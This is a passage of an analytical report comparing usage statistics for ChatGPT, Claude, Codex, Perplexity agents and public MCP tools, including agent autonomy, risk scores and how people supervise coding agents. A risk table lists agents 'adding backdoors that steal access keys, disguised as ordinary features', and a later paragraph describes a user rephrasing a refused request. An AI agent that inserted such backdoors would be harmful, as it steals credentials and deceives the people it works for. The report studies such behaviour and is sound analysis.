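OpenAI also reports that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use in early 2026, though it had declined, and that content creation was among the fastest-growing work tasks. These are presumably separate activities in O*NET's list, but they overlap, so it is hard to know whether people were bringing ChatGPT more or less creative work. Health-related documentation and information retrieval were also growing quickly. OpenAI thinks technical work was probably moving to coding agents such as Codex,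 which Signals leaves out.

### Claude from late 2025 to spring 2026

Anthropic counts conversations rather than messages and, until recently, sorted them mainly by the jobs they resembled. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 to more than 3,000 O*NET tasks, a much more detailed list than the 332 activities OpenAI uses. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, and the most common, fixing software errors, accounted for 6%.

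Tasks from computer and mathematical jobs made up 34% of Claude conversations, down from 40% in March 2025. Tasks from education and library jobs were second at 15%, up from 9% in January 2025. Most of the education category is help with coursework and revision. A student who asks for an explanation of osmosis is counted under the teacher's job, so the ranking doesn't show that teachers are Claude's second-largest group of users.

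The same edition divides conversations by how much the user takes part. Anthropic classes 52% as augmentation, in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude, and 45% as automation, in which the user hands the task over with little further input.

For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and the first-party API between 5 and 12 February 2026. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Anthropic attributes this partly to coding tasks moving to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API figures. Personal use grew from 35% of conversations to 42%, while coursework shrank from 19% to 12%. Students in some countries were on winter break, and a rise in sign-ups brought more casual users, who asked about topics such as sports results and the weather. If work, coursework and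 personal use cover every conversation, the work share stayed at 46%.

Anthropic's figures don't clearly support its explanation that coding has moved out of Claude.ai. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 34% of conversations in November and 35% in February, so their share didn't fall while the top ten lost five points. In March, Anthropic put the drop since August 2025 at 18%. That would make the August share about 43%, higher than the 40% that Anthropic in January had called the peak. Perhaps the two editions calculate the share from different totals. The fall from 40% to 34% between March and November 2025 is better evidence that coding's share of Claude.ai had declined, because both figures come from a single edition.

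In June, Anthropic began sorting what people get from a conversation into more than 30 types of output. The classifier covers chat and Cowork conversations from spring 2026, and 93% of them produced something it could label. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance made up about a third of the total, as did written products such as documents and presentations. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

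The outputs vary a lot with the user's purpose. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%), then an explanation (9%), an email draft (7%) or an analysis or summary (6%). Coursework conversations produced documents (21%) and explanations (20%) about equally often. Only 6% of personal conversations ended in a document, while 25% ended in an explanation and 22% in a recommendation. Weighting the explanation figures by February's mix of purposes gives

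0.46 × 9% + 0.12 × 20% + 0.42 × 25% ≈ 17%

which matches the published total. The same calculation for documents gives 14%, against a published 15%. So the mix of purposes in spring was probably close to February's.

The type of output doesn't always show whether a conversation was personal or for work. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and 80% of those that produced marketing content were for work. But 42% of translations were for work and 44% were personal, and plans, which include both workout schedules and business strategies, were split almost as evenly.

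### Which figures can be compared

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | One message from each sampled conversation (2025 study); messages (Signals) | Conversations | Nearly, for the 2025 study; less so for Signals |
| Not for work | 73% (June 2025) | 54%: 42% personal and 12% coursework (February 2026) | Roughly |
| Commonest kinds | Practical Guidance 29%, Writing 24%, Seeking Information 24% (mid-2025) | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% (spring 2026) | No: topics against outputs |
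| Coding | Programming 4.2% (2024–25) | Computer and mathematical tasks 35% (February 2026); code and technical outputs about 17% (spring 2026) | No: topic, occupation and output |
| Learning | Tutoring or teaching 10.2% (2024–25) | Coursework 12% (February 2026) | No: type of help against purpose |
| How people use it | Asking 49%, Doing 40%, Expressing 11% (2024–25) | Augmentation 52%, automation 45% (November 2025) | No: result wanted against degree of involvement |

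The non-work figures are the closest to a fair comparison, although they are eight months apart. Claude.ai's non-work share in February 2026 was close to ChatGPT's in June 2024, when 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Personal use had been growing on both services.

The last row is the easiest to misread, because Doing and Asking are not the same as automation and augmentation, though they sound similar. Suppose someone improves a cover letter over six rounds of suggestions. OpenAI would label each request for a revision as Doing, since the user wants ChatGPT to produce text. Anthropic would probably label the whole conversation as augmentation, since the user stayed involved. The learning row has a similar problem, because tutoring and coursework overlap only partly. An adult who asks out of curiosity how black holes work is getting only tutoring, and a student who asks for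 an essay is doing only coursework.

### Why coding looks so much larger on Claude

Chatterji and colleagues compared their 4.2% share for programming with the 33% in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two services' users. They also point out that the Anthropic study included only conversations that might involve an occupational task, which would raise coding's share by leaving out many requests for recipes and birthday messages.

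ChatGPT's larger share of non-work use explains very little of the gap. Technical Help, which includes calculation and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025, less than a third of Claude's 35%.

The choice of categories matters more. Suppose a biology student pastes in a script that won't plot her data and asks what is wrong. OpenAI's topic classifier would probably count this as computer programming. Anthropic's occupational measure would probably match it to fixing software errors, a programmer's task. But in the June figures, it would count as code only if Claude's main output was a corrected script. If Claude explained the mistake and left her to fix it, it would count as an explanation.

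That difference may be why code is about a sixth of Claude's outputs when computer and mathematical tasks were about a third of its conversations. But the June figures also come from a later period and include Cowork, so the change of category may not explain the whole difference. Computer and mathematical tasks on Claude are about eight times as common as programming on ChatGPT, while code and technical outputs are only about three times as common as Technical Help. The true gap is probably closer to three times, and it may be smaller still because OpenAI's model seems to undercount Technical Help.

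Data from a third service, Bing Copilot, suggests that Claude, rather than ChatGPT, has the unusual share of programming use. Hicke and Tomlinson found a 5.1% share for programming among Copilot's lighter users, which is close to ChatGPT's figure. Copilot is an imperfect baseline, but like ChatGPT it had a broad public audience. Google's study of Gemini isn't comparable because it covers only conversations about images.

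None of these shares covers the programming that people do in Codex or Claude Code.

### Common purposes and the long tail

The two companies categorize requests differently, but in both sets of figures people mostly want text at work and more often want answers outside it. Writing accounted for 40% of ChatGPT's work messages in mid-2025, and documents, emails, analyses and summaries together made up about a third of Claude's work conversations in spring 2026. Outside work, asking is the largest category of ChatGPT use, and explanations and recommendations make up nearly half of personal conversations on Claude.

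Use looks more concentrated when researchers sort it into fewer categories. ChatGPT's three leading topics account for 77% of use, but they contain 12 of the study's 24 narrower categories. Since the categories were chosen partly because people use them, it isn't very surprising that half of them hold three-quarters of the messages. Claude's ten most common tasks account for only 19% to 24% of conversations because they are ten out of more than 3,000. ChatGPT use could be just as varied as Claude use and still produce the 77% figure.

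Anthropic's more detailed list shows the long tail better. In November 2025, the roughly 3,000 tasks outside the top ten made up 76% of conversations. They averaged about one conversation in 4,000 each, and many must have been much rarer.

Individual users also try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI followed a sample of people who joined ChatGPT between October 2025 and May 2026, and sorted their messages using a newer classifier with 53 categories. Six months after joining, they were sending 50% more messages a day than in their first weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the number can never fall. Someone who asked for one poem in January and has only translated emails since would still count as having two uses.

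A small share of consumer chat can be a large number of requests. Data analysis made up only 0.4% of messages in the 2025 study, but at June 2025 volumes that was about 10 million messages a day.

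## What programs and agents ask models to do

Programming makes up a larger share of requests from software and agents than of requests people type into chat apps. Software work accounts for about half of the traffic on Anthropic's API and is the largest category of work people give Codex. Businesses also use agents for paperwork, sales and trading, but much less. These figures are harder to interpret than chat figures because a developer often sees only fragments of an agent's work.

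### Why agent traffic is harder to observe

Suppose a furniture shop has built two agents on Claude. One handles complaints by looking up the order, issuing a refund and emailing the customer, which takes three tool calls. The other maintains the shop's website, and it takes 60 tool calls to repair a broken checkout page as it reads files, edits them and reruns tests. Anthropic receives all of this as separate API requests and can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same job. Software can assess a single action in context, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. But Anthropic can't see whether the shop's manager checked the refund afterwards.

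Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product, but nearly all of those sessions are about software.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from both the API and Claude Code. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The API data is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. The researchers used the Claude Code data to measure how long Claude works without stopping and how people supervise it. They used Claude to classify the data.

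Sampling by tool call gives long jobs extra weight. The furniture shop had one website repair and one complaint, but the repair accounts for 95% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that this effect makes its sample over-represent software work.

### What businesses send through the API

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

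The Economic Index counts API records and matches them to occupations, as it does for chat. In November 2025, Anthropic found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of first-party API records, up from 44% in August. Fixing software errors accounted for one record in ten. Office and administrative tasks had risen three percentage points to 13%, which Anthropic attributes to businesses automating email, document processing, customer records and scheduling. Anthropic reports that by February 2026 the computer and mathematical share had grown by 14% since August. If that is a relative increase, the share is now about 50%, close to the figure for tool calls. The agreement is reassuring but could be partly luck, because counting single actions should favour coding more than counting records does.

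API use is also more concentrated than chat. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February, compared with 19% on Claude.ai. The API figure had barely moved since November, even though coding had grown. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, by then a large share of the API sample, breaks a coding job into smaller API calls, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. One repair might therefore count as three tasks (reading code, testing it and correcting it), which makes coding requests look more varied than they were.

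Two business workflows, sales outreach and automated trading, each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. In sales outreach, Claude researches potential customers, fills in their records and drafts emails to them, while in automated trading it monitors markets and proposes specific investments. Both were probably still small, since sales and finance each made up only a few percent of tool calls.

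Personal use is less common on the API and in Claude Code than in chat, but it rises at weekends. In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic reports that Claude Code sessions about the server side of applications and data storage fall most then, while those about designing AI agents, building trading systems and making games rise most.

### Risk, reversibility and human involvement

Claude also scored each API tool call in the agent study for risk and autonomy. On the risk scale, 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. On the autonomy scale, a low score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions and a high score means it is acting independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores. Some of the groups at the extremes were:

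| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
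| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions scored low on risk. Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions with one another, and gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level. Autonomous trading scored as less risky than installing a bug fix, which is hard to explain unless Claude judged most of the trades to be small or simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades took place. It also believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests of an agent's security, so the group at the top of the table may contain few real attacks. The averages can also hide dangerous actions, since a group with a mean risk of 2.2 could include one that puts somebody's life savings at risk.

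Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Irreversible actions are often harmless, as in Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer. Reversible ones can do damage if, for example, nobody notices a wrong figure in a payroll file until people have been underpaid.

The 0.8% also looks small partly because it is a share of tool calls rather than jobs. If the average job took 50 calls and no job included more than one irreversible action, 40% of jobs would include one. The real share of jobs could be much lower, because some jobs involve many irreversible actions, such as sending a thousand emails. Anthropic can't calculate it without grouping the calls by job.

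About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent was screening a customer's message for abuse, Claude could mistake the message for a person's instructions to the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the requests. Total involvement could be higher, because a company may have staff who review an agent's work later.

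Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

### How long Claude Code works, and how people supervise it

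A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic found that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have brought shorter tasks. People returning from holiday may also have switched from hobby projects to narrower work.

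The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models can already work more independently than people allow. That is plausible, although a changing mix of users could also produce a steady rise. Anthropic's comparison with METR's tests is weaker support. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic rightly cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the Claude Code figure measures how long the model ran. A fast model might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes.

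By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newer users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let Claude proceed and step in when something goes wrong.

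Experience may not be the only cause. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt. They still left about nine turns in ten uninterrupted, so the extra interruptions are compatible with close monitoring but don't prove it.

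Claude's own pauses are another check on its work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Claude classified 35% of these pauses as offering the user a choice between approaches and 11% as asking for approval or confirmation before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The rates of pauses and interruptions don't measure how often Claude should have stopped and didn't.

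### Codex counted by users and by tokens

Whether agents have overtaken chat depends on what is counted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with ChatGPT over the 28 days ending 11 June 2026. It divided users into three groups: people with personal accounts, people with organizational accounts, and OpenAI staff.

| | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens produced through Codex |
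|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The percentages cover only ChatGPT and Codex combined. Among individuals, under 1% of users use Codex, but it accounts for about a sixth of the tokens. The average Codex user must therefore generate at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average ChatGPT user generates in ChatGPT. For organizations, the ratio is between eight and ten.

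A percentage of tokens can also change a great deal depending on how an analyst averages it. For the average engineer with an organizational account, 26.8% of output tokens came from Codex. But of all the tokens those engineers generated together, 88.3% did. If user *i* generates *cᵢ* tokens in Codex and *tᵢ* in total, the two calculations for *n* users are:

average user's share = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ / tᵢ)

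share of all tokens = (Σᵢ cᵢ) / (Σᵢ tᵢ)

Suppose three engineers use only ChatGPT and generate a million tokens each, while a fourth uses only Codex and generates 22 million. Codex's share is 0% for three of them and 100% for the fourth, so the average is 25%. But Codex accounts for 22 million of their 25 million combined tokens, or 88%. Real legal staff show a similar gap, with Codex accounting for 1.9% of the average user's tokens and 17.6% of the combined tokens.

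The line between Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot isn't sharp, because both use external tools. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. ChatGPT has many more users, so it presumably accounts for a good deal of tool use.

In all three groups, the average Codex user mainly delegates software work, such as writing code, understanding existing code, testing changes, configuring applications and keeping engineering systems running. OpenAI's staff also use it for research, planning, recruiting and sales. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Growth was fastest among non-developers, though they started from a smaller base.

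Johnston and colleagues present agent use by OpenAI's staff as an indication of what such use may look like elsewhere once the obstacles are low. The staff have no usage limits, know the models well and work for the company that makes them. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. This is good evidence of how quickly an enthusiastic employer can change its workers' habits, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary law firm would want to do so.

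OpenAI's data also show agents working in parallel, which turn lengths don't measure. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% reached about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only with several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied.

### Growth in long tasks

Johnston and colleagues also had a model read requests and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For tasks estimated at an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

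These are shares of users, so they don't show that a quarter of tasks would take a person more than a working day. The figures could also rise simply because users send more requests, which gives each user more chances to send a long one. As a rough check, if each request had a fixed, independent chance of exceeding a given length, users would have to send about 14 times as many requests as before to explain the rise in the eight-hour figure, but fewer than three times as many to explain the rise in the one-hour figure. No single increase in volume fits both, so the mix of requests probably also shifted towards longer tasks.

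However, the sample contains only 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train models on their data, and the figures for February and March are incomplete. The estimates also describe what people asked for, so a request for a complete accounting system counts as a task of many hours even if Codex produces something unusable.

### Agents used for browsing and research

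The main evidence about agents that weren't designed for programmers comes from Perplexity, an AI search company. Its Comet browser includes an agent that can act on websites for the user, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that it works without approval steps once the user has started it. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed how people used the agent and found that productivity and learning made up 57% of requests. EMARKETER's summary of the results puts media and entertainment at 16% and shopping at 10%. So people mostly gave Comet the kinds of office work and study they might also bring to a chatbot. Comet was only a few months old at the time, and its early users may not resemble later ones.

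*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity's conversational product, Search, with its more autonomous agent, Computer, using cases in which a user began sessions on both with nearly identical requests. In these sessions, Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Matching the requests removes much of the difference in what people asked for, but perhaps not all of it. Someone might type the same question about a competitor's prices into both, hoping for a paragraph from Search and a finished spreadsheet from Computer. The matched cases also exclude anything that people would give to only one of the two products.

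Perplexity's 26 minutes can't be compared with Claude Code's 45 seconds, because Perplexity measured a whole session and Anthropic measured the median length of a single turn.

### The tools that developers make for agents

A company's data show only its own traffic. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools available to agents instead of their conversations. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools for tasks such as searching a calendar or sending a payment. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and had a model classify them.

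Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, while tools that only read or analyse information lost share. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Stein also looked at the stakes of decisions in the occupations each tool supports. Most tools that take actions supported occupations with medium-stakes decisions, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more of these tools than its high stakes would predict. The number of public servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually helped with lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools,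 for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

Publication and download counts measure use only indirectly. A developer can install a tool and never run it, or install it once and run it every minute. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. Those records leave out tools that were copied privately and tools that agents reach over the internet without installing anything. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, software's share was about 80% rather than 90%, which suggests that downloads over-represent developers.

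The use of action tools probably did grow, since browser and computer control became much more popular, but the size of the increase is also doubtful. Stein counted one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, a single installation adds three uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads a page. Some of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from servers that bundle more tools together.

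Stein also compared the tools with published usage data. Computer and mathematical work made up 92% of tool downloads, 58% of tokens on OpenRouter (a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models) and 30% of requests to Comet. It is a large part of all three, but downloads, tokens and requests are such different units that the gaps between the percentages are weak evidence of how the users differ.

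Public tools have the advantage that anyone can see them early. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their chat products. Public tools will become less informative if agents keep moving towards general-purpose ones. A payment tool has an obvious purpose, but when an agent uses a browser, Stein can see only that somebody downloaded it, not whether the agent ordered a sofa, filed a tax return or transferred money.

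## How products, users and access tiers shape the traffic

Two groups of users may ask for different things because they contain different people with different needs (a selection effect), or because the same people behave differently in different circumstances. For example, programmers choose Claude Code because they have programs to write, but a programmer who moves there from a chat app may also start handing over whole jobs that she used to do with Claude step by step. A company could separate the two explanations by assigning people to products at random or, less cleanly, by following the same people as their circumstances change, but most published comparisons do neither.

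### The same output from different products

In June 2026, Anthropic compared how much people leave to Claude's judgment in different products, rating each conversation's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translating a document scores low because the original text largely determines the translation, while building a website scores high because Claude has to choose among many designs. For 26 of 31 types of output, average autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. The gap was 0.37 points across all conversations and 0.53 for scripts and code snippets.

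People may delegate more when they produce the same thing in Claude Code, or they may simply produce different things there. A standard way to split such a gap is

gap = Σₖ m̄ₖ × (aₖ − a′ₖ) + Σₖ āₖ × (mₖ − m′ₖ)

For each output type *k*, *a* is the average autonomy and *m* is the type's share of conversations. Plain letters stand for Claude Code, primed letters for chat and Cowork, and a bar for the average of the two. The first sum measures extra delegation within each type, and the second measures the difference in mix. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of its gap (roughly 0.25 points) to extra delegation and the rest (roughly 0.12 points) to the mix. Blog posts are a clear case of extra delegation, since they take 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

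Model choice explains at most part of the gap. About 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class in this comparison, while only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations did. Even among conversations that used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher.

These comparisons control for the type of output or the model, but not for the person. Someone who writes blog posts in a programmer's tool is probably not a typical blogger, and may already have been delegating heavily for months. The posts may differ too, since one could be a personal essay and another software release notes. So the two-thirds figure is good evidence that similar outputs involve more delegation in Claude Code, but weaker evidence that switching to it would make a given person delegate more. Perplexity's comparison of its search and agent products comes closer to testing that, because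 it paired nearly identical requests from the same user.

The comparison also understates the difference between Claude Code and ordinary chat if Cowork, another agent product, involves more autonomy than chat does.

New features can also create requests. Chatterji and colleagues found that the multimedia share of ChatGPT requests spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools, then partly declined but stayed above its earlier level. The timing suggests that many people had wanted pictures before they could get good ones, though the tools may also have attracted new users. Either way, the earlier traffic was a poor predictor of how many people would ask for pictures once the tools improved.

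### Defaults, limits, refusals and bans

Sonnet was the default model on Claude.ai in February 2026. Anthropic found that paying users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that programmers may notice Opus does better work, that students may stay with Sonnet to avoid reaching their usage limits, or that Sonnet may already be good enough for most tutoring. The percentages are consistent with all three explanations.

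A usage limit can also change how many requests a study counts. Suppose a student has one message left before her limit resets, so she puts four chemistry questions into it. A study that counts messages would record one request instead of four. If she then continues on another company's chatbot, neither company has a record of all her work.

Refused requests still appear in the traffic, but refusals affect what people send next. A locksmith who asks how to open a particular safe might rewrite his question four times after a refusal. That is five requests if a study counts messages and one if it counts users. He might then stop asking such questions, and the count would fall even though he still has safes to open. If the developer later makes the model less cautious and he hears about it, the count would rise again.

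Chatterji and colleagues exclude users whose accounts OpenAI has banned or deactivated. If a man asks for help with malware in March and OpenAI bans him in April, a sample drawn in May won't include his March messages. This rule is sensible for a study of ordinary use, but it removes the accounts most likely to have asked for something dangerous. A low count of dangerous requests is therefore partly a result of the rule. The study also omits conversations that users have deleted. This would make embarrassing or frightening conversations look rarer too, since people presumably delete them more often than conversations about recipes.

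### Which people are in the data

Even within a single product, requests vary a lot with users' jobs. Chatterji and colleagues had occupation data for about 40,000 ChatGPT users. Technical Help made up 37% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, 16% of those from engineers and scientists, and about 8% of those from everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and several other characteristics changed the differences only modestly.

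A service that attracts more programmers will therefore receive more technical requests, even if its product is identical. With 5% computer workers and 95% from the groups at 8%, Technical Help would make up about 9% of work messages. With 30% computer workers, it would make up about 17%. (This assumes that everyone sends the same number of work messages, and programmers may well send more.)

About 30% of respondents to the survey that Anthropic linked to its Claude usage data were computer and mathematical workers, compared with 4% of US employment. Respondents came from many countries, so the US workforce is only a rough benchmark, but that can't explain such a large difference. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. The roughly 9,700 people who remained were fairly regular users who were willing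 to fill in a survey.

Only 12% of them were women. This could reflect who uses Claude, who answers surveys, or who had enough sessions to stay in the sample, and the linked sample alone isn't enough to tell which. The imbalance isn't typical of all chatbots. On ChatGPT, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after launch, but by June 2025 that had fallen to 48%, excluding names that Chatterji and colleagues couldn't classify.

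In Anthropic's sample, the share of women's sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. The share in which they handed over a task with little further input was 7.3 points lower. Because the comparison is between people in similar occupations, these gaps can't be explained simply by more of the men being programmers. The comparison doesn't show how women who rarely or never use Claude would use it.

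Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Anthropic says this is because managers mostly use Claude for other things. The occupation attached to a conversation may not be the user's own, as with the coursework counted under teachers' jobs.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, studied what happens when economists use such data to represent the workforce. For each occupation, they divided its share of a service's conversations by its share of US employment:

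ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

Computer and mathematical jobs account for 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of first-party API traffic. Their ψ, the share of usage divided by the share of employment, is therefore about 9 for consumer conversations and 15 for API traffic. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, so its ψ is about 0.08.

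Economists use these conversation shares to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then check whether employment has fallen in the more exposed ones. Yin and Ogut ran one such analysis ten times on the same US workers, changing only the source of the exposure scores. The largest estimated fall in employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A standard increase in exposure went with a fall of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest Claude.ai data and 0.22 using the latest. In a separate comparison, replacing Claude.ai data with API data turned the estimated fall into a rise that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

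Yin and Ogut's study gives good evidence that the source of the traffic changes the answer, but it doesn't establish that users' occupations are the whole reason. They attribute the reversal to differences between the two channels' users, because both channels run the same models and use the same classifier. But the channels also differ as products, and the API data can count one Claude Code job as several tasks. The conversation shares also don't directly measure who the users are, as the figures for managers show.

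### Early adopters, late adopters and countries

In February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Anthropic found that AI research and startup fundraising were among the subjects with the most experienced users, while haikus, sports scores and food for parties had some of the newest.

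People who had joined at least six months earlier were also about five percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The difference shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about four after further adjustments for country, model and purpose. These comparisons make it unlikely that experienced users succeed more only because they ask for easier things. But the data leaves out people who joined and then gave up, many of them presumably because Claude wasn't helping, so some of the apparent benefit of experience must come from their absence.

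In some lower-income countries, Claude users bring more complex work than users in richer ones. Anthropic's explanation is that technical enthusiasts adopt Claude first and still dominate where few people use it. If adoption spreads, the average request in these countries should become simpler, even if existing users don't change what they do. Chatterji and colleagues report especially fast growth in ChatGPT use in countries with a GDP of roughly $10,000 to $40,000 per person, where the same change could be under way.

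Users in lower-income countries also tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even after Anthropic adjusts for the mix of tasks. They could still differ from users in higher-income countries in many ways that the adjustment doesn't cover.

Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and traced the rise in non-work messages mainly to changes within each group. Later groups had higher non-work shares, but the share among the earliest users stayed very close to the share among all users.

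Following sign-up groups separates new users from existing ones, but it can't show whether existing users turned away from work or moved their work to a product outside the sample. Suppose an office worker sends ten work messages and ten personal ones a week from her own account. Her employer then buys organizational accounts, and she moves eight of the work messages there. The non-work share of messages on her personal account rises from 50% to 83%, although she is asking for the same things. Programmers who move to Codex raise the non-work share in the same way.

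### What one week can miss

About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations are personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends. Emotional support, medical questions and investment advice make up a larger share at weekends, while business correspondence and slide decks make up a smaller one. Anthropic found the biggest change in high-income countries.

A topic's share of conversations can rise even when the number of requests about it doesn't. Suppose people have 100 conversations on a weekday, 35 of them personal. If they have the same 35 on a Saturday but only 36 others, the personal share rises to 49%. The weekend rise in the share of medical questions could therefore come partly or entirely from people doing less work. Sleep advice's share may peak around 5 a.m. for a similar reason, since most people who might ask about work are asleep then.

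The weekend figures also don't show whether the same people switch from asking about slide decks to asking about symptoms, or whether different people log in. Work requests on nights and weekends skew towards tasks from better-paid occupations. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation for this pattern, since people in those jobs may be more likely to work outside normal hours, but it can't be sure what jobs these users have.

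A sample of seven consecutive days at least includes every day of the week. It can still badly misjudge anything that follows the calendar. The peak in tax-related conversations, at about eight times the May average, lasted through 14 and 15 April 2026 and ended sharply on the 16th. If every other day had matched the May average, a week containing both peak days would have given

(2 × 8 + 5 × 1) / 7 = 3

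times the May level. Over a full year, those two days would raise the average by only about 4%. So a researcher who sampled that week would report nearly three times the true annual share, and one who started on the 16th would have missed the peak completely. The days just before the peak were probably busier than normal too, which makes both figures rough.

Floods, bank failures and drug recalls don't come on fixed dates, so researchers learn little about what people ask during one unless they happen to be sampling conversations at the time. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which solves this problem for events within the sampling period.

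### Free, paid, organizational and restricted access

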